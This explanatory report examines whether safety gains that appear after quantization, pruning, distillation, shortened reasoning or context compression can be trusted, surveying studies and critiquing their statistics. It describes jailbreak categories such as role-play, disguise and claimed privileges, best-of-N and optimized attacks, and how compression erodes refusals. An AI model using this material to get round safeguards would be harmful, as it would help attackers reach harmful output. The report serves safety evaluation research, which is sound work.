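# When to trust accidental safety gains from model compression, distillation and sparsity

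## What are efficiency techniques, and what would it mean to trust a safety gain from one?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. What it has learned is stored in billions of numbers called weights, and each prediction requires arithmetic with a large share of them, which makes the model expensive to run. Efficiency techniques reduce the memory, computing or training a model needs, so that it answers faster, serves more people on the same machines or fits on a phone.

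These changes also alter behaviour, and sometimes the altered model does better on a safety test than the original. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) deleted a fifth of the weights in one part of a chatbot, and it refused more harmful requests. An accidental gain is an improvement on a safety measure that the change was not intended to improve. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compressing a model may weaken its tendency to refuse or "unintentionally strengthen" it.

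### How the techniques work

Quantization, pruning and distillation are the most common ways to compress a model, according to *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026), a survey for practitioners.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, while four bits can represent only 16. Suppose those 16 values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. A weight of 0.437 is then rounded to 0.4, and the computer stores a four-bit code for it plus the step size, which many weights share. The rounding error of 0.037 is small, but nearly every weight has one, and the errors can build up over a long chain of reasoning. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of seven compression methods, reports that 4-bit quantization shrank Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, from 14.96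 to 5.40 gigabytes.

Pruning sets some weights to zero, and sparsity is the share of values that are zero. If a model has five weights, 0.9, −0.4, 0.05, 0.6 and −0.3, the simplest rule zeroes 0.05 because it is closest to zero, which gives a sparsity of 20%. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a popular refinement, Wanda, that also accounts for how strong a signal each weight usually receives. If the input to the 0.05 weight has a strength of 10 and the other inputs have a strength of 1, that weight scores 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The −0.3 weight then has the lowest score, 0.3, and is zeroed instead.

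Wanda measures those signals on a sample of text, so the choice of sample determines which weights it keeps. When von Rad and colleagues replaced the usual web text with reasoning problems, a pruned Llama's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 36.9% to 55%. An engineer who picks a calibration sample with speed in mind therefore unintentionally chooses which behaviours the pruning damages.

Setting weights to zero speeds up a model only if the hardware can skip the zeros. In the same comparison, zeroing half the weights in no fixed pattern raised speed by about 2%, while zeroing two in every block of four, a pattern that some chips can exploit, raised it by about 70%.

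Activation sparsity applies the same idea to activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes for each input. If five activations are 2.1, 0.03, −0.02, 0.8 and 0.01, a rule that zeroes every activation with magnitude below 0.05 leaves two of them, and the machine can skip the weights that would have multiplied the other three. Pruning removes the same weights for every input, whereas activation sparsity zeroes different activations for different inputs, so the model uses somewhat different weights for a harmful request than for a recipe. *La RoSA* (2025) is one of several methods that bring activation sparsity to language models.

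Distillation trains a second, usually smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a teacher. After the words "The capital of France is", the teacher might give 90% to "Paris", 6% to "Lyon" and 4% to everything else, while the student gives 60%, 30% and 10%. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this gap. A standard measure of the gap, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds up *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over the options, where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* the student's. It is 0.23 here, and would fall to 0.04 if the student reached 80%, 12% and 8%. The student learns from the teacher's smaller probabilities as well as its top answer, but only on the texts included in training. Distillation is also slow. Von Rad and colleagues put the training of one distilled Llama at about 140 hours, whereas Wanda pruned the original in 41 seconds.

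Engineers can also shorten the model's input without changing its weights. Context compression does this by replacing a long prompt with a compact encoding of it.

### How laboratories measure safety

Most safety tests start with a list of harmful requests. The tester sends each one to the model, and a judge, which may be a person, a list of key phrases or another model, labels the answers. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. A model that declined everything would score 100%, so careful studies also report how often the model refuses harmless requests. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) reports both. Under one compression method, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmful prompts fell from 96.15% to 36.54%, while its refusals of safe prompts stayed near zero. The compressed model still distinguished harmful prompts from safe ones,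 but far less reliably.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define the attack success rate as the fraction of attacks that the judge counts as having drawn out undesirable behaviour. Many of the attacks are jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as a role-play or in code, to get round the model's safety training. They point out, however, that studies mostly count goals rather than attacks. If an attacker tries one request 392 times and succeeds once, some studies record a success for that request, while others allow only one try.

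Whether attack success is counted per try or over many tries matters a great deal for small gains. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. If the chance per try falls to 0.5% in a compressed model, a single-try test shows attack success halved, but an attacker with 392 tries still succeeds at least once 86% of the time.

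Real models behave similarly. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 plain requests with no jailbreak, drew 50 answers to each at a very random setting, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had reported 31% for single answers. The two teams used different judges, and some requests were barely harmful (one asked for tips on adult dating apps), so the exact gap means little, but one would expect a higher rate from 50 answers than from one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, likewise found that models that seem robust in ordinary tests can quickly become less so when an attacker samples many answers.

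A determined attacker studies the defence as well as repeating attempts. A static test measures how a model behaves on average against a fixed set of attacks written without knowledge of the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the method to suit the particular defence. No known model withstands every attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute spent two years testing leading systems and found that all of them could be bypassed in some way, as CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* reported. The useful measure is therefore how much effort a bypass takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) borrows the term "work factor" from classical security for the computational effort an attacker needs, and proposes measuring it for language models by counting arithmetic operations.

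### Three changes that look alike

Suppose a model's attack success rate falls from 20% to 10% after compression. The model may have become harder to misuse, meaning that it can still do the harmful task, but an attacker has to spend more effort to make it do so, even with methods that were not in the test.

A compressed model may also score as safer because it has become less capable. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) left smaller models out of a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks because they often score near zero through "capability ceilings rather than safety refusal". Compression can have the same effect on a larger model. After Wanda zeroed half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights, von Rad and colleagues measured a safety score of 100.67, on a scale where the uncompressed model has 100, but accuracy on school mathematics had dropped from 76.8% to 19.5%. Someone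 who saw only the safety score would have missed that drop. Safety can't be inferred from capability either. Across 17 pairs of model and method, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04.

How much safer a model looks because it is less capable depends on the scoring. Hasan and colleagues sorted answers into refused, incomplete and correct, and counted incomplete answers as successes for the attacker, so a model got no safety credit for trying the task and failing. This strict rule is a good one for this purpose. A judge that credits the attacker only with useful answers will rate a model as safer whenever compression makes its answers worse. Such a judge may still be the right choice for estimating harm, and *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) criticises earlier automatic graders for giving high scores to answers from models that were willing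 but incapable. A laboratory needs to know whether its scoring measures refusal or harm.

Inability to cause harm is a valid reason to call a system safe. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to structured arguments that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe, illustrates this with a robber who fails to steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant, may be in jail, or may simply choose not to steal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) groups trained refusal and inability together as limits internal to the model. For accidental gains, it is better to treat them separately because they fail in different ways. An attacker can get around refusal with a cleverer prompt, while overcoming inability takes further training or outside tools that supply the missing skill.

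The remaining possibility is that the model only scores better on the test without being any safer. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) describes a phrase-matching judge that missed one model family's refusals because the models typed a curly apostrophe and the phrase list had a straight one. With such a judge, compression that changed only a model's punctuation would change its measured refusal rate. A jailbreak tuned to the exact weights of the uncompressed model may also fail on the compressed one only because the weights have changed, and then work again once an attacker retunes it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats it as a general hazard in the field that a safety metric can improve while the property it is meant to measure remains uncertain.

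### Four degrees of trust

An accidental gain starts without things that a designed safeguard has from the outset. A designed safeguard is a measure that someone built to reduce a stated risk, with a specification and a person responsible for it. The AI Security Institute asks developers, as the first of five steps in evaluating safeguards against misuse, to state what requirements those safeguards should satisfy. Nobody has written such a statement for a side effect of rounding. A laboratory can still put some trust in it, and there are four degrees:

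1. Record the gain.
2. Keep it as an extra layer while relaxing nothing else.
3. Claim safety credit for it in a risk assessment, which means reporting a lower estimated risk because the feature exists.
4. Let it replace another safeguard.

In an invented example, an uncompressed model answers 100 out of 1,000 harmful requests. A filter stops 80 of those answers, and a second filter stops half of the remaining 20, so 10 reach users. Tests suggest that a compressed version answers only 50 of the 1,000 requests. For simplicity, the example assumes that each filter stops the same share of answers as before.

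| What the laboratory does | Harmful answers reaching users if the gain is real | If it is not | The laboratory's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the gain | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Keeps it as an extra layer | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Claims safety credit | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Drops the second filter | 10 | 20 | 10 |

A false record does little damage. It may lead a later team to pursue a compression setting that has no special merit, but a better test can correct the record.

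Keeping the compressed version as an extra layer has more drawbacks than the table suggests. The laboratory now prefers that version partly for its supposed safety, so it may pass over a more accurate one or accept more refusals of harmless questions. Users are no worse protected than before, but the danger comes later, because people easily start to rely on a layer that has been in place for a year.

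Wrongly crediting an efficiency technique with a safety gain leaves the system unchanged but gives the laboratory a false picture of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) suggests where such credit would enter. It argues through numbered claims, some about what the company's models are unlikely to be able to do and others about how likely it is that harm would be mitigated. Outsiders also examine such claims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did so for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. If one of the claims relies on a false safety gain, the company will underestimate the total risk when it decides on release and access.

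The "jailbreak tax" is a close precedent. It is the loss of ability that a model suffers when a jailbreak forces it to work through a cipher or an elaborate disguise. Nobody designed the tax, but it protected people because attackers got worse answers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured it at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. They advise against relying on the tax in safety cases. The protection had largely gone on the stronger model, so a laboratory that assumed it would carry over from the weaker one would have been wrong.

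Replacement is the only one of the four that can leave users worse off than they were before anyone noticed the gain. In the example, the number of harmful answers rises from 10 to 20. If the laboratory keeps using the test that produced the false gain, it will still count 10.

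## How often do efficiency techniques make language models safer, and how often less safe?

Where researchers published enough figures to count changes in both directions, compression reduced safety about three times as often as it improved it, and twelve times as often among changes of five points or more. Because gains are less common than losses, a laboratory has less reason to take a new one at face value.

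### What the first surveys found in 2024

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, compressed three models of 13 billion weights each with five methods and scored them on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and ethics. Quantization to 8 bits changed the scores little, and none fell by as much as 3 points on a 100-point scale. Pruning half the weights lowered at least three of the eight scores by more than 5 points.

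Some scores improved at 4 bits. Llama 2 13B Chat's ethics score, which measures how well a model recognises immoral actions, rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ and to 62.8 with AWQ, two methods that use a small sample of text to limit the damage from rounding. The other two models showed similar gains.

The ethics score combines four tasks. In one, the prompt includes an evasive phrase meant to make an immoral act look acceptable, and the 4-bit model was misled by it less often. In the other three, the model mainly declined fewer questions. The ethics score therefore rose as refusals fell, which a refusal test might have recorded as a loss of safety. The 8-bit model predicted people's incomes more fairly, but only because it declined to answer more than half the time. The 4-bit model became fairer without declining more often.

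These gains were fragile. At 3 bits, the ethics gain vanished and GPTQ lowered the model's score for avoiding toxicity by about 50 points. Even at 4 bits, GPTQ's ethics and fairness scores could vary by more than 5 points depending on which random sample of text it used. Hong and colleagues noticed that gains often appeared where the uncompressed model did badly, and a low score has more room to rise than to fall.

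In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that some harms fell and others rose when they pruned and quantized Llama 2 and a fine-tuned relative, Tülu 2. They tested versions of each with 7 and 13 billion weights. Heavily pruned models produced less toxic text, but only because they no longer wrote proper English and the automatic classifiers counted gibberish as harmless. On multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, bias mostly held steady or rose.

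Averages also hid changes for particular groups. When Xu and colleagues quantized Llama 2 13B to 8 bits, its bias score rose by 9.4 points for age but fell by 1.2 for combinations of race and gender. A developer who reported only the score for race and gender could truthfully claim an improvement.

### Quantization

Many developers check a compressed model's general quality first and test its safety only if something looks wrong. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether that shortcut works. The study covers six baselines and 45 compressed versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion weights. Of the compressed versions, 34 used GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, at roughly 2 to 8 bits per weight. The other 11 used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits.

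In nine of the 45 versions, quality held steady or improved while refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Kadadekar calls these "hidden-danger" cases because they would have passed a quality check. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. The worst was Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ, whose refusals fell by 68 points while its main quality score rose by 8.5. A tenth version didn't meet the definition because its quality dropped by 2.1 points, just over the limit of 2.

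Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and the relationship in every pair changed direction between models. For example, one common quality score rose with refusals in three models but fell as refusals rose in the other three. A developer who predicts safety from quality using one model's results could therefore get the direction wrong for another model.

The number of bits was a poor guide to the effect on safety too. At 4 bits, refusals, as counted by a judge model, changed by at most 2.7 points under the GGUF format but by as much as 57 points under AWQ. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) describes an audit of 66 quantized models by Kharinaev and colleagues, which also found that no method was consistently safest.

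Kadadekar also defined the opposite case, over-refusal, in which quality falls by at least 5 points while refusals rise by at least 5. The paper's tables list no such version. They show the size of the largest change in refusals for each format, but not whether refusals rose or fell, so they cannot be used to tell whether there were smaller gains.

Other studies do record higher refusal rates. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Engineers can quantize this cache as well as the weights. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 65.3% of 320 harmful requests with a full-precision cache, 76.6% with a 3-bit cache and 34.7% with a 2-bit cache.

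The 3-bit model refused about 61 requests that it had previously answered, but it also answered about 25 (12%) of those it had previously refused. Refusals rose overall, but the change helped any attacker who wanted one of those 25 answers. Across five of the models in the study, each tested at four levels of precision, refusals rose in only 3 of 20 comparisons. This was one of the three, and the other two rises were below one point.

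Researchers can also overlook gains in their own data. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models of 1 to 8 billion weights on 100 harmful requests, before and after two kinds of quantization and two levels of pruning. It reports how many answers switched between refusal and compliance, and how many of those switches were lost refusals. The rest were new refusals. For the 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, 21 answers switched, of which 5 were lost refusals and 16 were new ones, so the number of refusals rose by 11.

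The same subtraction for all 24 comparisons gives 145 new refusals and 125 lost ones. Refusals rose in 12 comparisons, fell in 6 and stayed the same in 6. Li and colleagues conclude that compression "systematically degrades guardrails", but their figures don't support this. The figures are also only weak evidence of a benefit, because the study counted any reply containing a word such as "illegal", "dangerous" or "harmful" as a refusal, so a helpful answer with a warning could count as one.

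Some apparent safety gains are too small to be meaningful, and others appear only because the model has stopped giving valid answers. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), AWQ raised Gemma 7B's share of safe answers from 92.9% to 93.7%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of about 1.5 points. SmoothQuant cut the same model's unsafe answers from 6.9% to zero because 99.8% of its outputs were no longer valid answers.

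Averages can also hide changes in how often models refuse harmless requests. Abbas and colleagues found that small models refused, on average, 18.6% of these requests at full precision and 19.1% at 4 bits, but the rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Safety also includes behaviours other than refusal, such as avoiding stereotypes. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested three models of 4 to 7 billion weights on 12,148 questions about people from different social groups. The correct answer to each question was "unknown", because the text did not contain enough information to answer it. The share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% at full precision to 24.2% at 3 bits.

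Each model answered every question five times. Rath and Maliakkal also picked out the questions that never drew a stereotyped answer at full precision, and the table gives the share of these that drew at least one after quantization.

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

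These questions started with no stereotyped answers, so the rate could only rise. On questions that had almost always drawn a stereotyped answer, the rate fell from 95.8% to 70.6% at 3 bits. Compression disrupted both good and bad behavior, but the models started with more good behavior than bad.

### Pruning and distillation

Hasan and colleagues found that light pruning increased refusals, but results for heavier pruning depend strongly on the model. Von Rad and colleagues zeroed half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with two methods, Wanda and SparseGPT. Their safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and willingness to answer harmless questions, and is scaled so that each uncompressed model scores 100. After pruning, Llama scored 100.7 and 100.9, while Qwen scored 76.7 and 78.3.

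Zeroing two weights in every block of four damages ability more than the gentler pruning does. Under Wanda, this pattern cut Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics from 75.8% to 39.4%, yet its safety score rose from 76.7 with the gentler pruning to 89.3. This may be because the weaker model produced less usable harmful material. But Llama's safety score fell from 100.7 to 95.7, so lost ability can't fully explain the results.

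Von Rad and colleagues scored the safety of 17 models compressed by pruning, quantization or distillation. Three scored higher than their uncompressed versions, all by less than 2%, and eight scored more than 10% lower. The researchers also scored the models on truthfulness, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. Across all six properties, 18 of the 102 scores were higher than the uncompressed model's. Qwen accounted for 14 of those 18 gains, none of them in safety. A laboratory that tests many properties should therefore expect to find a few gains, even in a model that has become less safe overall.

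Rath and Maliakkal (2026) repeated their stereotype test on pruned models in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*. Pruning half the weights of Mistral 7B with Wanda raised the model's share of stereotyped answers from 28.2% to 51.9%. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3.5%, so a routine check would have shown little wrong.

Gemma 2 9B hardly changed under the same treatment, and Phi-3.5-mini improved slightly, from 14.9% to 14.4%. Phi-3.5-mini's stereotyped answers about age fell from 30.1% to 22.4%, but those about race rose from 7.9% to 10.8%. At 70% sparsity, all three models gave far more stereotyped answers than before.

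Results for distillation seem to conflict, probably because studies make different comparisons. Von Rad and colleagues compared each of three students with the larger model from which it was cut and found that all three had lost safety, with scores of 86.4, 84.2 and 71.9. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) looked at small models that learned from a stronger teacher and reports that distillation made them more trustworthy. A student can be safer than it was before training and still less safe than its teacher. The comparison with the teacher is the relevant one for a laboratory deciding whether to replace the teacher with the student.

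### Shorter reasoning and compressed prompts

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and each extra word takes computing time. Zeng and colleagues tested ways of shortening these chains in models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They measured safety mainly by the share of 400 harmful requests that received a safe response.

The share of safe responses rose in 3 of 18 comparisons, fell in 14 and stayed the same in one, excluding a method that Zeng and colleagues designed to preserve safety. L1, a training method that teaches a model to reason at a chosen length, reduced the share of safe responses from 68.8% to 58.8% for Qwen3 8B, but the model became better at multilingual questions and at admitting when a text did not contain an answer. The share also fell by 10 percentage points for the largest model, which has 32 billion weights.

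The largest gains came from merging, which combines the weights of two or more models, but the effect depended on the method. Two merging methods raised the share of safe responses from 71.5% to 75.2%, while three others, starting from the same base model, reduced it to between 62.0% and 64.5%.

Two safety tests of the same change can give opposite results. When Zeng and colleagues added "Be concise" to Qwen3 8B's instructions, its share of safe responses fell from 68.8% to 63.0%. But in a test where the model uses tools over several steps, it completed fewer harmful tasks, down from 55.5% to 52.0%.

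Context compression had the most consistent effect. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* reports tests of four models, each with about 7 or 8 billion weights, on three sets of harmful requests. Refusal rates fell in all 12 comparisons, by 5 to almost 60 percentage points. One version of Mistral 7B refused 57.5% of requests on a standard benchmark before compression and 16.5% after.

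However, this experiment was harsher than normal use because it compressed the user's whole request. Most systems compress a long background document and leave the request in ordinary text. The result shows what compression can remove, but it is a poor estimate of how often this happens in deployed products.

### A rough count

Five of these studies report enough figures to count changes in both directions: those by von Rad, Li and Zeng and their colleagues, and the two on KV caches and context compression. Together they contain 91 comparisons of a compressed model with its original on refusals or a similar safety score. The columns for large changes use percentage points, except for von Rad and colleagues, whose scores are percentages of the original model's score.

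| Technique | Comparisons | Safer | Unchanged | Less safe | Gains of 5 or more | Losses of 5 or more | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight quantization | 18 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 | Ethics scores rose at 4 bits; stereotyping rose at 3 bits |
| KV cache quantization | 20 | 3 | 0 | 17 | 1 | 6 | One model refused more overall but answered some requests it had refused |
| Pruning | 20 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 5 | At 50% sparsity, stereotyping soared in one model and barely moved in two |
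| Distillation | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Fairness rose in one student and fell in two |
| Shorter reasoning | 18 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 7 | One change did worse on single requests and better on tasks with tools |
| Context compression | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | Refusals of harmless requests stayed near zero |
| Total | 91 | 21 | 7 | 63 | 3 | 36 | |

Safety gains are fairly common, occurring in 21 of 91 cases, or 21 of 79 without the artificial context-compression experiment. Most are small, with 18 of the 21 below 5 points. A two-point rise in refusals after compression is ordinary, and a different model or setting could easily produce a drop instead.

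Large gains are rare, and all three in the table have obvious weaknesses. Two come from the smallest model in Li and colleagues' study and depend on the study's crude keyword test. The third comes from the 3-bit cache for Llama 3.1 8B, with which the model also began answering requests it had previously refused. Hong and colleagues measured an ethics gain larger than all three, but it concerned judgements about immoral acts and came with fewer refusals.

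### Why compression weakens safety behaviour

Compression methods preserve what their designers chose to measure, which is rarely safety. Rath and Maliakkal suggest that the weights that make a model cautious contribute little when it processes the web text Wanda uses to choose which weights to remove, so Wanda removes them while leaving the model's fluency intact. This fits the results for Mistral 7B, whose stereotyping rose sharply while its perplexity barely changed, but it does not explain why the same method left Gemma and Phi almost unharmed at the same sparsity.

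Context compression has a similar weakness. Its designers train an encoder to preserve the meaning of a text, without any examples of refusal. Earlier research found that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds roughly to one direction in its internal activity. The further a request pushes the activity in that direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, harmful requests that normally pushed the model strongly towards refusal no longer did so after compression, even though the compressed versions still conveyed their meaning.

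Quantization seems to work differently. Kadadekar found that the refusal direction hardly moved, even in versions that had lost most of their refusals. Its similarity to the original stayed above 0.97, where 1 means identical. The neurons most involved in distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was equally true of versions that kept their refusals, so it cannot explain why only some versions lost them.

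Refusals may also be easy to disrupt because they depend heavily on their opening words. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* cites evidence that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of a reply. If rounding makes "Sure" slightly more likely than "Sorry", the rest of the reply can change. Consistent with this, the versions in Kadadekar's study that lost the most refusals also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways.

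Very strong compression can damage a model's general ability to follow instructions. Hong and colleagues instructed Llama 2 13B Chat to avoid toxic content. The 3-bit GPTQ version responded to 80% of the prompts in the toxicity test, while less compressed versions responded to between 10% and 60%. The 3-bit version also failed to follow simple formatting instructions, so its higher response rate was part of a wider failure.

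Rath and Maliakkal suggest that stereotyping got worse because the models became less able to say "I don't know". The share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% at full precision to 63.1% at 3 bits. When a model no longer identifies a question as unanswerable, it falls back on associations from its original training text. This would also explain why the damage was hard to detect with perplexity, which improves when a model reproduces those associations.

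### Why the count is only a rough guide

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. Kadadekar's largest has about 7 billion weights, and none in the two stereotype studies has more than 9 billion. Von Rad and colleagues compressed models of up to 70 billion weights and found that the larger ones generally kept more of their abilities, but they tested those models on mathematics and text prediction, not safety. The 10-point loss in Zeng and colleagues' 32-billion-weight model suggests that size alone does not prevent such losses. None of these studies covers the much larger systems that leading laboratories sell.

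The studies also reuse the same few models. Llama 3.1 8B is in four of the five studies behind the count, and comparisons often differ only in the number of bits. The 91 comparisons therefore provide much less information than comparisons on 91 unrelated models would. If Llama 3.1 8B is unusually robust, it makes compression look safer in every study that includes it.

Differences in measurement can be as large as the effects being measured. Uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B refused 65.3% of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark in the KV cache study and 84.0% in the context compression study. The selection of requests, the settings and the judge could all contribute to this 19-point gap, which is larger than any gain in the count. In Kadadekar's study, the measured refusal rate for one version of Mistral 7B differed by 65 points depending on whether a list of phrases or a judge model was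 used to identify refusals. Kadadekar's main finding is more reliable than this difference suggests, because all ten hidden or nearly hidden dangers remained after a second judge model relabelled 11,470 answers.

Publication also distorts the evidence, because a large loss or a surprising gain makes a better paper than a model that hardly changed, and authors choose which results to emphasise. Safety researchers have reason to stress losses, while developers of a compression method have reason to stress that it does no harm, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear. Li and colleagues left gains out of their text but published enough detail for readers to recover them. Kadadekar's tables single out the dangerous versions, so the count had to exclude that study's 45 compressed versions.

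## Is a measured gain real, or noise and a change in the measure?

The pruned Llama 2 Chat that Hasan and colleagues tested in 2024 probably resisted their ten main jailbreaks better than the original model. Their evidence that it resisted anything else is much weaker, and the closest test on newer models found no overall gain from light pruning. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it reports enough numbers for readers to check its results, and later work shows how to fix its weaknesses.

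### What Hasan and colleagues did

Wanda, the pruning method they used, scores each weight with this formula:

score = |*Wᵢⱼ*| × ‖*Xⱼ*‖

*Wᵢⱼ* is the weight that connects input *j* to output *i*. The second factor, the strength of the incoming signal, is the norm of input *j*, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values over the calibration sample. An input with the values 3, 0 and 4 has a norm of 5, so a weight of −0.2 attached to it scores 1. Wanda compares each weight only with others that feed the same output, so every output loses the same share of its connections.

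Hasan and colleagues pruned three chatbots with 7 billion weights each: Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. They removed 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers, which control how much each word draws on earlier words, and did not retrain the models afterwards.

The test used 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories such as cybercrime and misinformation. Each task appeared in ten jailbreak templates, for a total of 2,250 prompts. Four templates had the model play a character, three disguised the task as another kind of work, and three presented the user as having special privileges.

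Llama 2 Chat refused more often as sparsity rose to 20%, where its refusal rate was on average 8.5% higher than before pruning. At 30% sparsity, it refused less often than before pruning. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral hardly improved.

Lost ability does not explain the gain at 20%. Llama 2 Chat's score fell only from 48.3% to 47.5% on a broad knowledge test and from 19.7% to 18.2% on school mathematics.

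### Why pruning might help

Hasan and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization, which means restricting a model so that it learns broad patterns instead of chance details in its training data. They suggest that light pruning removes some of the chance details the model has learned, so its safety training works more reliably on unusual prompts such as jailbreaks.

They looked for signs of this in the model's attention. After pruning, each word drew on fewer other words. Attention among the words of the harmful task also increased, while their attention to the disguise around them decreased. This effect peaked at 20% sparsity, as refusals did. The match is suggestive, but it rests on four sparsity levels (0%, 10%, 20% and 30%), and anything else that rose and then fell would match equally well. A stronger test would change the attention directly, without pruning, and check whether refusals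 change too.

The pruned model also assigned the jailbreak templates higher perplexity than the original did, meaning it rated their text as less likely. That fits the idea that it treats them as abnormal text, although a model can rate a prompt as unlikely and still comply with it.

Finally, they applied Wanda to linear regression, a much simpler model, on artificial data. Pruning 30% of the weights significantly reduced the error on new data in 9 of 12 settings. Eight of the reductions were below 1%, and the largest was about 2%. Wanda can therefore act as a regularizer, but the experiment can't show that it did so in a chatbot.

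The regularization account also has to explain why Mistral gained almost nothing. Hasan and colleagues suggest that pruning strengthens whatever safety a model already has, since Llama 2 Chat was the safest at the start and gained the most, while Mistral was the least safe and gained the least. With only three models, the rankings by initial safety and by gain would match by chance one time in six.

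### Is 8.5% more than noise?

Random variation between prompts is unlikely to explain the main result. If the 8.5% gain is in percentage points and the model refused about 70% of the prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, and the gain would be about six times that.

That calculation treats the 2,250 prompts as independent, but they share ten templates. If pruning raised refusals for one template from 10% to 95% and left the other nine unchanged, the average would rise by 8.5 points, although the model would have become resistant to only one trick. Judging whether the gain extends to new jailbreaks therefore requires knowing how many of the ten templates improved. If all ten did, a sign test gives a 0.2% probability of a result at least as lopsided by chance. If eight improved and two got worse, the probability is 11%.

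*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks even without compression. Pruning may likewise have replaced some of a model's weaknesses with others, and a fixed set of ten templates would catch only some of the new ones.

The 8.5% is also the best of several results. Hasan and colleagues tried pruning the attention layers, the other main layers and all layers together, and found that 20% pruning of the attention layers gave the highest resistance. Picking the best of several noisy results exaggerates the gain. If nine pruned versions had no real effect and each measured change varied randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the nine would show a gain of about 3 points on average. Noise of that size would not explain the whole 8.5%, but the true gain is probably smaller than reported.

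### Four successes in ten, then none

Hasan and colleagues also used an optimized attack, in which a program searches for text that makes the model comply. It succeeded on 4 of 10 prompts against the uncompressed model and on 0 of 10 against the model pruned to 30% sparsity. They report a p-value of 0.03, meaning a difference at least this large would occur 3% of the time if pruning had no effect.

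The figure matches the 0.025 from a pooled z-test. That test approximates the possible results with a bell curve. Statisticians usually want at least five expected successes in each group before relying on it, but here the expected number is two.

Fisher's exact test needs no such approximation because it counts the possibilities. Four of the 20 results are successes. There are 4,845 ways to choose 4 results out of 20, and in 210 of them all 4 come from the uncompressed model. If compression had no effect, the probability of this outcome would be 210/4,845, or 4.3%. An equally extreme result in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.087, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

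If both models faced the same ten prompts, a paired test suits the data better. Four prompts changed from success to failure and none changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%.

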